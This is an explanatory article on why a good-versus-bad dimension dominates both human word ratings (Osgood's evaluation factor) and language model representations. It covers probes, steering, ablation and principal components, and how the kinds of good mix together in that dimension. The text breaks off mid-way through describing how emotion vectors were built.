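# Good versus bad in language model representations: why it explains so much variance and what it mixes together

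## Kinds of good, and how a direction in a model is measured

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Researchers studying these numbers often find a pattern that separates good things from bad ones, and in many analyses no other pattern accounts for more of the variation. Decades earlier, psychologists found a similar pattern in how people rate words. When volunteers rate words on scales such as kind–cruel or fast–slow, the factor that accounts for the most variation in their ratings is good versus bad, which psychologists call the evaluation factor.

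"Good" does not seem to be one property. A rescue, a soup, a sentence and an answer that pleases its reader can all be good, and Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) point out in *Value Entanglement* that people do not confuse one kind with another. Yet models seem to store much of it along a single line. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) scored 301 words on 28 scales in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, using the internal word vectors of Google's Gemma 3 models. The bad–good scale contributed most to the leading component in all three model sizes. To tell whether such a line represents one property or a mixture, we need to know what the kinds of good are and how researchers find the line.

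### Six kinds of good

Valence is how positive or negative something is, without saying in what respect. The respects are the kinds of good. Six of them come up again and again in work on language models:

- Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text.
- Pleasantness is how good or bad something feels to whoever undergoes it.
- Approval is being liked or endorsed by a person or a grader, whether or not that is deserved.
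- Moral rightness belongs to deeds and intentions. Cho and colleagues measured it by asking people to rate sentences from −10 (very morally wrong) to +10 (very morally virtuous).
- Correctness is meeting a standard that does not shift with anyone's liking: grammar for a sentence, truth for a claim, passing its tests for a program.
- Economic value is the price something fetches. Cho and colleagues took it from retail listings.

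These kinds of good usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse. The five cases below are enough to distinguish every pair.

| Case | Sentiment | Pleasantness | Approval | Moral rightness | Correctness | Economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kind lie: telling a poor singer she sang beautifully | positive | pleasant to hear | liked | disputed | false | none |
| A painful cure | – | painful | endorsed by the patient | right to give | the right treatment | expensive |
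| A well-written threat | negative | frightening | unwelcome | wrong | grammatical | none |
| The manuscript of a bleak, much-loved poem | negative | enjoyable | liked | – | – | high |
| A fake medicine with a cheerful label | positive | – | liked until exposed | wrong | false claims | high |

Human ratings support some of this. In the survey by Cho and colleagues, the sentence "I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients" averaged +8.21 for grammar and −8.14 for morality, while "I donating my kidney save a stranger's life" averaged −3.71 and +9.53. To vary price without changing the morality of the deed, Cho and colleagues kept the kidney donation and changed the watch on the nurse's wrist from a $25 Casio to a $7,500 Omega.

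The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave a longer list in *Varieties of Goodness* (1963). A good knife serves a purpose, a good chess player has a skill, a good heart is healthy, and a good wine gives pleasure. Things can also be beneficial, or good *for* someone or something. His examples in the chapter *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness* include medicine for the sick and rain for the crops, neither of which has to be pleasant. A person can also be good at something immoral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Value Theory* includes the ordinary sentence "Mack is a better thief than Jack."

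In his opening chapter, *The Varieties of Goodness*, von Wright was certain that the varieties are not species of one general goodness, in the way that men and dogs are both mammals, though he admitted he had no conclusive argument. He also denied that "good" is merely ambiguous, like "port" for a harbour and a wine. French *bon*, Russian *dobrij* and Greek *agathos* cover much the same range, and a coincidence of vocabulary would be unlikely to recur across languages. He took moral goodness to be derivative and meant to define it through what is beneficial. Wiggins (2009) later tried to order the varieties around the idea of a being's faring well, which worked fairly well for medical, technical and instrumental goodness but less well for hedonic and ethical goodness. If von Wright was right, a model could have a strong good–bad direction even though no single property lies behind it.

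Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), which Cho and colleagues cite, adds that goods differ in *how* people should value them as well as in how much. Respect and affection, for example, are different responses rather than different amounts of the same response, so a single number for "goodness" leaves out the difference between them.

The difference between approval and correctness matters most when people grade a model's answers. In *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, von Wright describes a man who prefers one knife to another. The man can be wrong if he says it cuts more smoothly, but not if he just likes it, perhaps because it belonged to his grandfather, and in that case he hasn't judged it as a knife.

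*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes states that feel good or bad from preferences, judgments that something is valuable, and beliefs about how someone feels. An actor, for example, can keep track of an injured character's pain without feeling any. Williams cites the psychologists Itkes and Kron, who call the felt response "affective valence" and stored knowledge about value "semantic valence". A direction that separates pleasant texts from unpleasant ones could reflect semantic valence without affective valence. Many emotion researchers use plain "valence" for the pleasant–unpleasant dimension, as *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) does. This wider sense is safer for language models, since few experiments establish how their positive and negative items differ.

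### Hidden states, directions and projections

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has one vector for each token, called the hidden state. Researchers also call this the residual stream because every layer adds its result to a running sum (*Nine Emotion Centroids*, 2026). The vector has 3,072 numbers in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, and 8,192 in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. To get one vector for a whole text, researchers usually average the token vectors or use the last token's vector. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, tried both methods on these models and got consistent results.

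A direction is a vector in this space along which some property varies. The simplest recipe for finding one is the difference in means. Take a set of good texts and a set of bad texts, average the hidden states within each set, and subtract:

d = m₊ − m₋, where m₊ = (1/n₊) Σ h(x) over the n₊ good texts, and m₋ is the same average over the bad ones.

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the good texts averaged (4, 3) while the bad ones averaged (1, −1). The difference between these averages, d, is (3, 4). Dividing d by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). A new text's score is its projection onto this direction, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A text at (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

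The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share on average and keeps every average difference between them, including unintended ones. Cho and colleagues built their morality direction from 48 sentences about good deeds and 48 about bad ones. The good deeds included smuggling clean water into a war-torn city, and the bad ones included setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami. These two deeds differ in moral rightness, but also in sentiment and in how much a reader would approve of them. To check for unrelated influences, the researchers projected onto the direction items with known ratings for the size of animals, the temperature of US states and the wetness of weather, and found no significant correlation. This rules out some accidental correlations but not a contribution from another kind of good, because none of the three controls is a kind of good.

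Cosine similarity compares two directions by scaling both to length 1 and projecting one onto the other. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated, at right angles) to −1 (opposite). In 3,072 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine only about 0.02 away from zero, so even 0.2 is much larger than random directions would usually produce. But real hidden states do not fill their space evenly, so a set of comparison directions is a better guide than the theoretical figure. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found an average cosine of 0.26 among six moral directions, such as care versus harm and loyalty versus betrayal, and 0.013 for non-moral concepts with directions built in the same way.

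### Probes, steering and ablation

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training on labelled examples sets the weights, and the list of weights is a direction. A probe can be accurate even when the data don't pin down its direction well. Reblitz-Richardson's probes each had 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training texts, so many different directions would sort those texts correctly. Reblitz-Richardson therefore retrained each probe on 200 resampled versions of the data to see how far the direction moved.

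A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. *Nine Emotion Centroids* cautions that a direction can predict an attribute by correlation alone, without producing any of the behaviour. Researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses the information.

Steering adds a direction to the hidden state while the model runs. Kozlowski and Boutyline used h′ = h + α‖h‖d̂, where d̂ is the unit direction, ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state and α sets the strength. They chose α = 0.33, large enough to change the answers but small enough to keep them coherent. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities and turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Without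 steering, being trusted with something important rated 2465 and helping to defraud elderly people rated 583. Adding a "blissful" direction at the words describing an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding a "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

Ablation removes a direction to test what depends on it: h′ = h − (h·d̂)d̂. The text at (2, 1) scored 2.0 along (0.6, 0.8), so ablation moves it to (0.8, −0.6), where its score is zero. Cho and colleagues got unreliable results from this, so they subtracted twice the amount, which would change the example's score to −2.0. This intervention is stronger than removal, and a change in behaviour could come from reversing the signal as well as from removing it.

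An ablation is also a poor test of whether the model holds the same information elsewhere. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports that a sentiment probe in Qwen3-4B ranked a random positive text above a random negative one 90.9% of the time. After the researchers removed a valence direction and trained a new probe, the figure was 90.7%. The removed direction carried more sentiment information than random directions did, but other directions carried enough to make up for nearly all the loss.

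### Principal components and shares of variance

Unlike the difference in means, principal component analysis doesn't need labels. It finds the direction along which the items in a table spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. These directions are called components. Variance measures spread, and each component's share of the variance is the variance along it divided by the total.

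Suppose that ratings on two scales, kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, correlate at 0.8, and that each scale is rescaled to a variance of 1, so the total variance is 2. The first principal component is the sum of the two ratings divided by √2. Its variance is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8)/2 = 1.8, which accounts for 90% of the total variance. The second is their difference divided by √2, with a variance of 0.2. The first component could be called "goodness", but kindness and beauty are still different things, and the second component, with the remaining 10%, captures where they differ, as in someone who is beautiful but cruel.

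If k scales all correlate equally at c, with c above zero, the first component's share of the variance is [1 + (k − 1)c]/k. Ten scales that correlate at 0.8 give 82%. If we add two scales to the original two, say wet–dry and old–new, that don't correlate with each other or with the first two, the total variance rises to 4. The first component still has 1.8, so its share falls from 90% to 45%. The ratings on the original scales haven't changed, but the share depends on which items and scales are included.

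The same dependence appears within a single model. Kozlowski and Boutyline projected 360 words onto 32 scale directions, and the first three components explained more than 70% of the variance. When they analysed the directions themselves, without the words, the first three components explained over 45% in the small Llama model and over 33% in the large one. Unrelated scales would give about 3% per component, so both results show that the scales overlap, but neither is the single correct figure for the share of variance explained.

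The result also depends on whether the average vector is subtracted first, as analysts normally do. When a set of directions all lean the same way, subtracting the average removes that shared lean. If Reblitz-Richardson's six moral directions all had cosines of exactly 0.26, the shared part would account for 38% of the total without subtraction, compared with 18% for the non-moral set. With the average subtracted, the shared part would be gone and the six directions would spread over five dimensions, the most possible.

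A principal component can also serve as a direction. For *Nine Emotion Centroids*, the researchers wrote about 50 short passages for each of nine emotions, averaged the hidden states for each emotion and took the first component of the nine averages as a valence axis. No one labelled the passages positive or negative, but the choice of emotions partly substituted for labels. Sofroniew and colleagues did much the same with 171 emotion words. Their first component explained 26% of the variance and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports a matching first component in two open models, with peak correlations between 0.72 and 0.83, but the exact direction varied with the layer and the collection of stories.

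With other items, good versus bad may not be the first component. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters, including consultants, bards and ghosts. The first component ran from fantastical figures to roles that resemble the models' default assistant persona. Explaining 70% of the variance among the characters took between 4 and 19 components. On ordinary chat responses, the components derived from the characters explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in hidden states. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the response.

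## How good versus bad became the first factor in human word ratings

The studies that identified the evaluation factor began with Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois who became interested in synesthesia, in which one kind of sensation triggers another. *Surveying Cultures* (Heise, 2010) describes research that impressed Osgood, in which people who listened to classical music largely agreed on which moods and colours went with it. They agreed even more when they matched mood words to colours with no music playing. Osgood then studied stereotypes and found that people use many rating scales almost interchangeably. When they judged social concepts, their ratings on fair–unfair, kind–cruel, valuable–worthless, honest–dishonest and even high–low all correlated at 0.90 or more. If so many scales carry the same information, a few dimensions might replace them.

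### From ratings to factors

In Osgood's method, the semantic differential, people rate a word such as "tree" on seven-point scales with opposite adjectives at the ends, such as good–bad or large–small. The middle position means neither adjective fits better, and the three positions on each side, moving outward, mean "slightly", "quite" and "extremely". The ratings give each word a profile of numbers. In one of Osgood's examples, people rated both "eager" and "burning" as very active, but rated "eager" as quite good and "burning" as a bit bad.

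Researchers next correlate every scale with every other scale across all the ratings. With 76 scales, this gives a 76-by-76 table. They then use factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that would account for the correlations. Factor analysis is closely related to principal component analysis, but researchers usually keep only a few factors and then rotate them, turning the axes so that each scale lines up with as few as possible. When the factors are uncorrelated, a scale's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the scale's variance that the factor accounts for. A loading of 0.8, for example, means the factor accounts for 64% of the variance.

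Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum published their results in *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957). For the most elaborate study, 100 undergraduates rated 20 concepts on 76 scales taken from *Roget's Thesaurus*, and the researchers ran the analysis on the university's five-ton computer. Three factors stood out:

- Evaluation runs from good to bad.
- Potency covers strength, size, weight and toughness.
- Activity covers speed, excitement and agitation.

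Osgood's group extracted further factors too, but these changed from one analysis to the next.

Darnell (1964) examined the evaluation factor more closely in a later replication, his doctoral thesis *A Technique for Determining the Evaluative Discrimination Capacity and Polarity*. He had students at Kansas State University rate 20 of Osgood's concepts, including "mother", "sin", "feather" and "tornado", on 50 of Osgood's scales. The table gives some of the loadings, with the evaluation factor's sign chosen so that good is positive.

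| Scale | Evaluation | Potency |
|---|---|---|
| good–bad | 0.81 | −0.05 |
| fair–unfair | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| kind–cruel | 0.77 | −0.13 |
| pleasant–unpleasant | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| valuable–worthless | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| honest–dishonest | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| beautiful–ugly | 0.69 | −0.12 |
| tasty–distasteful | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| strong–weak | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| hard–soft | −0.21 | 0.70 |
| large–small | −0.09 | 0.71 |

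Fairness, pleasantness, value, beauty and taste are different kinds of good, but they all load on one factor, evaluation. The loadings are well below 1. Honest–dishonest, for example, has a loading of 0.71, so evaluation accounts for about half the variance in its ratings (0.71² = 0.50). The rest is error, other factors or something particular to honesty.

### What share of the variance evaluation takes

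Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum wrote that evaluation regularly came first and explained about half to three-quarters of the "extractable" variance, which is the part of the total variance that the factors explain together. Potency typically explained about half as much as evaluation, and activity about as much as potency or slightly less. Evaluation's share of the total variance is smaller. In Darnell's replication, evaluation explained 24.7% of the total, potency 9.0%, and two further factors 6.7% and 5.2%. The four factors together explained 45.5%, so evaluation accounted for 54% of the extractable variance.

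The share of variance explained also depends on whether ratings are averaged. Osgood, Ware and Morris (1961) found that replacing individual ratings with each concept's average greatly raised this share but left the pattern of loadings unchanged. Averaging removes disagreement between people, most of which no factor could have captured. A study of average ratings will therefore report higher shares than one that pools individual ratings, even if people in both studies think about words in the same way.

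Activity is a less secure factor than evaluation and potency. Darnell compared his factors with those from Osgood's original 50-scale study and found high agreement for evaluation and potency. The similarity coefficient was 0.91 for potency but only 0.27 for activity.

### Other languages, and the move to valence

Reviewers of *The Measurement of Meaning* objected that Osgood's group had tested other languages with translated English scales, which could have carried over peculiarities of English. Osgood responded with a much larger project in which every community supplied its own adjectives. Osgood, May and Miron's 1975 book on the project covered 21 combinations of culture and language, including Pashto in Afghanistan, Kannada in India, Finnish, Thai and Serbo-Croatian. The total later rose to about 30, and Tzeng writes in *A Quantitative Method for Separation of Semantic Subspaces* that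 evaluation, potency and activity were dominant throughout. All the raters were teenage boys, mostly at city high schools. The researchers chose them because they had full command of their language and little exposure to other cultures, and because girls' access to schooling varied more around the world.

Communities can share the evaluation factor and still disagree about which things are good. Heise reports that in an analysis of 611 concepts he carried out with Sewell, average evaluation ratings by Black teenagers in Chicago correlated at 0.65 with those of white Americans, compared with 0.38 for potency and 0.03 for activity. Between white Americans and Germans, the correlations were 0.83 for evaluation, 0.66 for potency and 0.58 for activity. In both comparisons, people agreed most about evaluation.

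The linguist Uriel Weinreich made a more basic criticism in 1958, arguing that the scales capture the feelings words call up rather than what words mean. Osgood largely accepted this. By 1962 he was presenting the three factors as dimensions of feeling and noting their similarity to a theory from the 1890s, in which Wilhelm Wundt arranged feelings along three lines: pleasant–unpleasant, arousing–subduing and strain–relaxation.

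In 1974 Albert Mehrabian and James Russell recast evaluation, activity and potency as three emotional responses: pleasure, arousal and dominance. Later researchers mostly replaced "pleasure" with "valence". The valence, arousal and dominance scores in the large word lists that researchers now compare with language models are based on this scheme.

Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ousiometrics* that the method changed along with the name. Osgood's volunteers rated words on dozens of simple scales, and the three dimensions came out of the analysis. In later studies, people rated words directly on the three dimensions, which the researchers described with clusters of terms. For a 2018 list of about 20,000 English words and phrases, the high end of valence was described as "happiness, pleasure, positiveness, satisfaction, contentedness, hopefulness". None of these terms refers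 to fairness, honesty or kindness, which were among the strongest scales on Osgood's evaluation factor. Valence in the modern lists is therefore closer to pleasantness than evaluation was, and the two measures can differ for something that is right but painful.

### Why evaluation comes first

Osgood's explanation was that judging things good or bad is a basic function of the mind. In 1957 he and his colleagues traced it to the "bedrock of rewards and punishments" that people have received or expect. In 1962 he added that feelings are not tied to any one sense. A sweet taste, a rising melody and a caress can all produce the same kind of feeling, so people can apply evaluative words to almost anything. By 1971 he was also appealing to evolution. As Tzeng summarises it, an animal that is to survive has to react differently to signs of good and bad, strong and weak, and active and passive things.

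This explains why people would have a good–bad reaction to most things. It doesn't predict how much of the variance in a set of ratings that reaction will explain, because that also depends on which scales the researcher chooses.

Suppose that people rate words on 28 scales, as in the 301-word survey that Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline compared with language models. Each scale has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 28. Twelve of the scales are evaluative, and every pair of them has a correlation of 0.6. The other 16 don't correlate with any other scale. The variance along the first component is then 1 + 11 × 0.6 = 7.6, or 27% of the total. If only four of the 28 scales are evaluative, that variance falls to 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, or 10%.

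The choice of scales can also change the order of the factors. If eight of the 28 scales measured potency and correlated with one another at 0.6, their component would have a variance of 1 + 7 × 0.6 = 5.2. Potency would then rank second, behind the component for the twelve evaluative scales, but it would rank first if there were only four evaluative scales.

Osgood's scales leaned towards evaluation. In Darnell's results, 24 of the 50 scales loaded above 0.5 on the evaluation factor. He called the set "predominantly evaluative" and, for his main experiment, added 25 scales that had low evaluative loadings in the thesaurus study.

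The choice of concepts matters too. Osgood's group deliberately balanced good concepts with bad ones, and strong concepts with weak ones. A list that contains both "mother" and "sin" will produce a wide spread on every evaluative scale. When Osgood, Ware and Morris had American students rate only statements of different ways to live, evaluation, potency and activity merged into a single factor, which the researchers called "successfulness".

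Some pairings of scale and concept also lead raters to evaluate the concept as good or bad. Tzeng's examples are rating "sympathy" from hot to cold and "tornado" from fair to unfair. A tornado can't literally be unfair, so a rater who has to mark the scale will probably mark how bad tornadoes seem. The more such pairings a study includes, the more of its scales will behave like a good–bad scale.

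In the cross-cultural project, Osgood's group tried to take the choice of scales out of the researchers' hands. Heise describes the procedure, which they repeated in each community:

1. One hundred boys each gave one adjective for each of 100 common nouns, such as "bread", "thief" and "Wednesday", which produced 10,000 answers.
2. A computer procedure reduced these to about 60 adjectives. It favoured adjectives that the boys used often, that they used for many different nouns, and that overlapped little with other adjectives.
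3. Ten sophisticated speakers of the language supplied opposites, and the researchers kept 50 pairs.
4. Local staff added ten pairs that they thought might matter in their community. After some first factor analyses, the researchers cut the 60 pairs back to 50.
5. Two hundred other boys rated the original 100 nouns on these scales.

The overlap rule removes near-duplicates such as "nice" and "pleasant", which should have made evaluation less prominent, so the result is better evidence for Osgood than the English studies were. The rule favouring common adjectives probably had the opposite effect. The researchers expected evaluative pairs to predominate, so they asked local staff to add other kinds.

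The procedure answers the objection that Osgood's group hand-picked the scales. It also makes the two explanations more compatible. If people care a lot about whether things are good or bad, they will use many words for it, and a fair sample of their adjectives will contain many evaluative scales. In that case, evaluation comes first because of how people describe things, as Osgood thought, but the exact percentage of variance it explains still depends on the sample of adjectives and nouns.

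### Whether evaluation is one thing

Osgood's group wrote that evaluation could be divided into secondary factors, or "modes", suited to different kinds of object, and that what counts as good depends heavily on the concept being rated. Strength, for example, is good in an athlete or a politician but not in a painting. The statistician Harold Gulliksen, reviewing their book in 1958, thought this variation was large enough that a general factor analysis of many concepts could be quite misleading.

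Darnell used an invented example to show how combining ratings of different concepts can hide a relationship between two scales. Suppose people think a large profit is better than a small one and a large loss is worse than a small one. The large–small and good–bad scales then correlate at 1 for "profit" and −1 for "loss". If a researcher combines the two sets of ratings, the correlation is zero, so size looks unrelated to goodness even though everyone used size to judge both concepts.

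To test how common this is, Darnell asked 139 students to mark where the best and worst imaginable examples of each of 20 concepts would fall on 75 scales. On 72 of the scales, the students agreed about which end was better for at least four concepts. These included 44 of the 46 scales that earlier factor analyses had classed as non-evaluative. Colorful–colorless separated best from worst for 17 concepts, two more than good–bad. The evaluation factor therefore contains only the adjectives that keep the same good end from one concept to the next, which "kind" does far more consistently than "large".

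When the concepts are alike, the evaluative scales themselves come apart. Mayerberg and Bean (1978), in *Two Types of Factors in the Analysis of Semantic Differential Attitude Data*, had 311 graduate students in education rate six mathematical concepts, such as "algebra" and "statistics", on 14 scales that were all supposed to be evaluative. Instead of pooling the concepts, they treated each pairing of a concept and a scale as a separate variable, which gave 84 variables and nine factors. Some factors reflected a general attitude to one concept. Others ran across the concepts and grouped the scales by meaning:

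- lucid, clear and intelligible
- simple and easy
- valuable, meaningful, important and useful
- good, on its own

An analysis with 84 variables can easily produce small factors, so nine is probably too many to take at face value. But when Mayerberg and Bean enlarged the sample to 667 people and kept people, concepts and scales distinct in the analysis, they still found three groups, which they named "important", "pleasant" and "easy". They also cite an earlier study by Komorita and Bass (1967), in which people rated two concepts on purely evaluative scales and the ratings of each concept still split into three factors.

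In a further set of ratings, 584 first-year students rated three concepts about themselves and three about studying. Mayerberg and Bean used five scales each for evaluation, potency and activity. The scales broke into small clusters rather than the usual three factors, and some factors for a single concept combined scales from all three dimensions. A scale that measures evaluation across a broad list of words may therefore measure something else when the words all concern one topic.

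These results are consistent with Osgood's. "Mother" and "sin" differ in pleasantness, moral standing and value all at once, and such large shared differences outweigh the smaller ones between kinds of good. "Algebra" and "statistics" differ much less in overall goodness, so it is easier to see that a subject can be useful without being pleasant. Broad lists produce a single strong evaluation factor, so finding one is weak evidence that people fail to distinguish the kinds of good.

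### Separating feeling from description

If evaluation dominates the ratings, removing it should show what else they contain. Kuusinen tried this in 1969 with data from 50 Finnish men who had rated 25 kinds of person on 59 scales. Twelve of the scales were markers, four each for evaluation, potency and activity. He partialled out the markers, removing their influence from the correlations among the other 47 scales, and then factor-analysed what was left.

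Murray Miron, one of Osgood's collaborators, objected that this removes most of what the scales have in common. A small calculation shows the problem. Suppose that honest–dishonest and kind–cruel each correlate at 0.8 with good–bad and at 0.7 with each other. With good–bad held constant, the correlation between them becomes

(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.06 / 0.36 ≈ 0.17.

Honesty and kindness now look almost unrelated. If both are moral qualities, and being moral is part of being a good person, then the calculation has removed their shared moral content along with the general feeling. We can't tell from the ratings alone how much of each it removed.

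Tzeng reanalysed the same Finnish ratings with a method that keeps both affective and descriptive meaning. He factor-analysed all 59 scales together and kept seven factors. He then rotated them to concentrate the twelve markers in three dimensions, which held 94% of the markers' total squared loadings. These three dimensions form the affective part of the space. Tzeng treated the other four, which are at right angles to the first three, as descriptive meaning. A scale can have loadings in both parts.

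The four descriptive dimensions were morality, predictability, humility and sociability. Morality had high loadings for "honest", "moral", "trustworthy", "faithful" and "reputable". "Honest", "trustworthy", "faithful" and "reputable" also loaded strongly on the evaluation factor, so these raters' moral judgments were partly correlated with general evaluation and partly independent of it. The morality factor also had high loadings for "usual" and "necessary", and Tzeng described it as socially preferable behaviour, which is broader than moral rightness.

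Tzeng's method resolves the complaint about lost information, but not Miron's underlying difficulty. Any part of honesty that lines up with the evaluation markers still counts as feeling by definition, even if it is moral content that honesty and goodness really share.

### Power, danger and structure

Dodds and colleagues accept that a few dimensions capture much of what isolated words convey, but they think researchers have chosen the wrong axes. Valence, arousal and dominance are supposed to be independent, yet valence and dominance correlate at 0.49 in the 2018 list of 20,006 entries and at about 0.72 in an earlier list of nearly 14,000 words.

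Saif Mohammad, who compiled the 2018 list, suspected that raters in the earlier study had not fully understood the difference between the two. Dodds and colleagues think the correlation is real. Other data give Mohammad's suspicion some support, since Heise found that some people rate a concept's potency and activity according to their evaluation of it, but this does not rule out a real connection as well.

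Dodds and colleagues applied singular value decomposition, which here does the same job as principal component analysis, to the three scores for every entry in the list. The first component, which they call goodness, is roughly

0.86 × valence − 0.15 × arousal + 0.48 × dominance.

The first component explains 55.6% of the variance. The second, aggression, explains 35.3% and runs from words such as "siesta" and "calm" to "battle" and "conquer". The third, structure, explains 9.1% and separates "stone" and "protocol" from "confetti" and "popcorn".

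They then turned the goodness and aggression axes by 45 degrees to get two new ones:

power = (goodness + aggression) / √2

danger = (aggression − goodness) / √2

Rearranging these gives goodness = (power − danger) / √2, so good–bad becomes a diagonal from weak and dangerous to powerful and safe. "Success" scores 0.76 for power and −0.05 for danger, so on this account its goodness of 0.57 comes mainly from its power. "Murderer" scores 0.08 for power and 0.68 for danger, so its goodness of −0.42 comes from its danger. A word with a power of 0.6 and no danger has the same goodness, 0.42, as a word with no power and a danger of −0.6, even though the first might describe a triumph and the second a quiet afternoon.

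Rotating the axes doesn't improve the fit, because the two axes still span the same plane and explain the same 90.9% of the variance. Power and danger each explain 45.5%, but they correlate at −0.22, whereas goodness and aggression are uncorrelated. Good–bad is still the leading dimension by variance alone.

The main argument for the new axes comes from how often people use each word. Dodds and colleagues weighted the words by their frequency in seven collections of text, including English fiction, Jane Austen's novels, *The New York Times*, Wikipedia and Twitter. In every collection the words leaned towards safety, with no similar lean towards power or weakness. Earlier research found that people use positive words more than negative ones. Dodds and colleagues argue that this positivity is the safety bias measured along an axis at an angle to the safety axis.

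However, that finding is about which words people use most and doesn't show which distinctions they draw when they judge. A few very common words can also shape the result. In three of the collections, the word "be", which falls on the safe side, determines which cell of the power–danger chart is fullest.

The analysis also uses only three broad ratings per word, so it can't reveal divisions within goodness that valence and dominance don't already reflect. Dodds and colleagues recommend that future studies start from 20 to 50 simple scales, much as Osgood did.

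Their work on fictional characters comes closer to this. They analysed ratings of 2,000 characters from 341 stories on 464 trait scales, and the power and danger axes appeared without rotation. The first component ran from fools to heroes, and its leading scales included lazy–diligent and incompetent–competent. The second ran from angels to demons, with scales such as forgiving–vengeful and kind–cruel. The villainous–heroic scale fell on the diagonal between the two components.

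For these characters, being good at things and being good to others are nearly independent, and neither component captures good versus bad as a whole. This may be partly due to the choice of items, since stories often include capable villains. With Osgood's lists of everyday nouns, raters had less reason to separate ability from kindness, so the two could merge into a single factor.

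## How much variance good versus bad explains in language models

Researchers can build a table like Osgood's from a language model by using projections in place of questionnaire ratings. Kozlowski and colleagues did this and compared the result with a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on 40 scales. About 24 people rated each word on each scale. Kozlowski and colleagues kept the 301 words that the models store as single tokens and dropped 12 scales that nearly duplicated others, produced too much disagreement or had too few pairs of opposites.

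For each of the remaining 28 scales, they took ten pairs of opposites, such as good–bad and great–awful. They subtracted one word's vector from the other's, scaled each difference to length 1 and averaged the ten:

d = (1/10) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻) / ‖a⁺ − a⁻‖

A word's score on a scale is the cosine similarity between its vector and d. The vectors come from the embedding matrix, the table where a model looks up each token's starting vector before the first layer. A word has the same starting vector in every sentence, so these results are about what the model stores for a word in general, not about hidden states, which change with context.

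The scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. The relationships between scales matched more closely. Each of the 378 pairs of scales has one correlation in the survey and another in the model. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the two sets of correlations agreed at 0.82. They still agreed at 0.73 when Kozlowski and colleagues used the model's whole vocabulary, so the overlap between scales isn't specific to the survey's words.

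The first three components explained between 40% and 55% of the variance in the models' scores. If the scales were unrelated, each component would explain 3.6%, so three would explain about 11%. In the human ratings, the first three components explained an even larger share.

The survey's first component resembled the good–bad component in the Gemma models. Bad–good and sick–healthy were most closely related to it, and its most extreme words were "fraud" and "thief" at one end and "graceful" and "peace" at the other. Fraud is morally wrong, sickness is unpleasant, and grace is mostly a matter of beauty, so the component already combines several kinds of good in the human data.

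The second component differed between people and models. In the survey, it ran from "lazy" and "soft" to "sword" and "army", which fits Osgood's potency dimension. In the Gemma models, the leading scales were blank–colorful and bland–savory, and the words ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery". Kozlowski and colleagues called this "vibrancy". The third component roughly matched Osgood's activity dimension in both people and models. Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

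These percentages are shares of the variance in 301 words' scores on 28 chosen scales. We can infer little from them about the word vectors, which have more than a thousand numbers each. If words were spread evenly through a space of 3,000 dimensions, 28 directions at right angles would account for only 28/3,000, or 0.9%, of the variance. Real word vectors are not spread evenly, so the true figure will differ, but the first component can still explain much of the variance in the scores even if it explains little of the variance in the vectors. The choice of scales also affects the share, as it does with human ratings.

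Another approach avoids choosing scales by testing how well word vectors predict human ratings of valence, arousal and dominance. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* describes such a test with GloVe, an older system that learns one fixed vector per word from the words that appear near it. Across 13,915 words, the predicted and human ratings correlated at 0.73 for valence, 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal. The predictions used only the leading principal components of the vectors, and a tuning procedure kept 18 for valence, 54 for dominance and 80 for arousal. This is weak evidence that valence lies in higher-variance components than the other two, because the procedure also favoured stable and interpretable results.

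Valence ratings are supposed to measure pleasantness. The direction that best fits them has words like "exquisite" and "celebrate" at the positive end, and "criminal", "violent", "heinous" and "vile" at the negative end. The negative words involve crime and moral condemnation, but people also find them unpleasant, so their position isn't a mistake in the fit. A direction fitted to pleasantness will therefore also separate many morally good words from morally bad ones.

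### Emotion stories

The best-known result from hidden states is the 26% that Sofroniew and colleagues found for the first component of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To understand what this is a share of, we need to know how they made the emotion vectors:

1. The model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion, which gave 1,200 stories per emotion.
2. The researchers averaged the hidden states in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then averaged over all the stories for that emotion.
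3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions.
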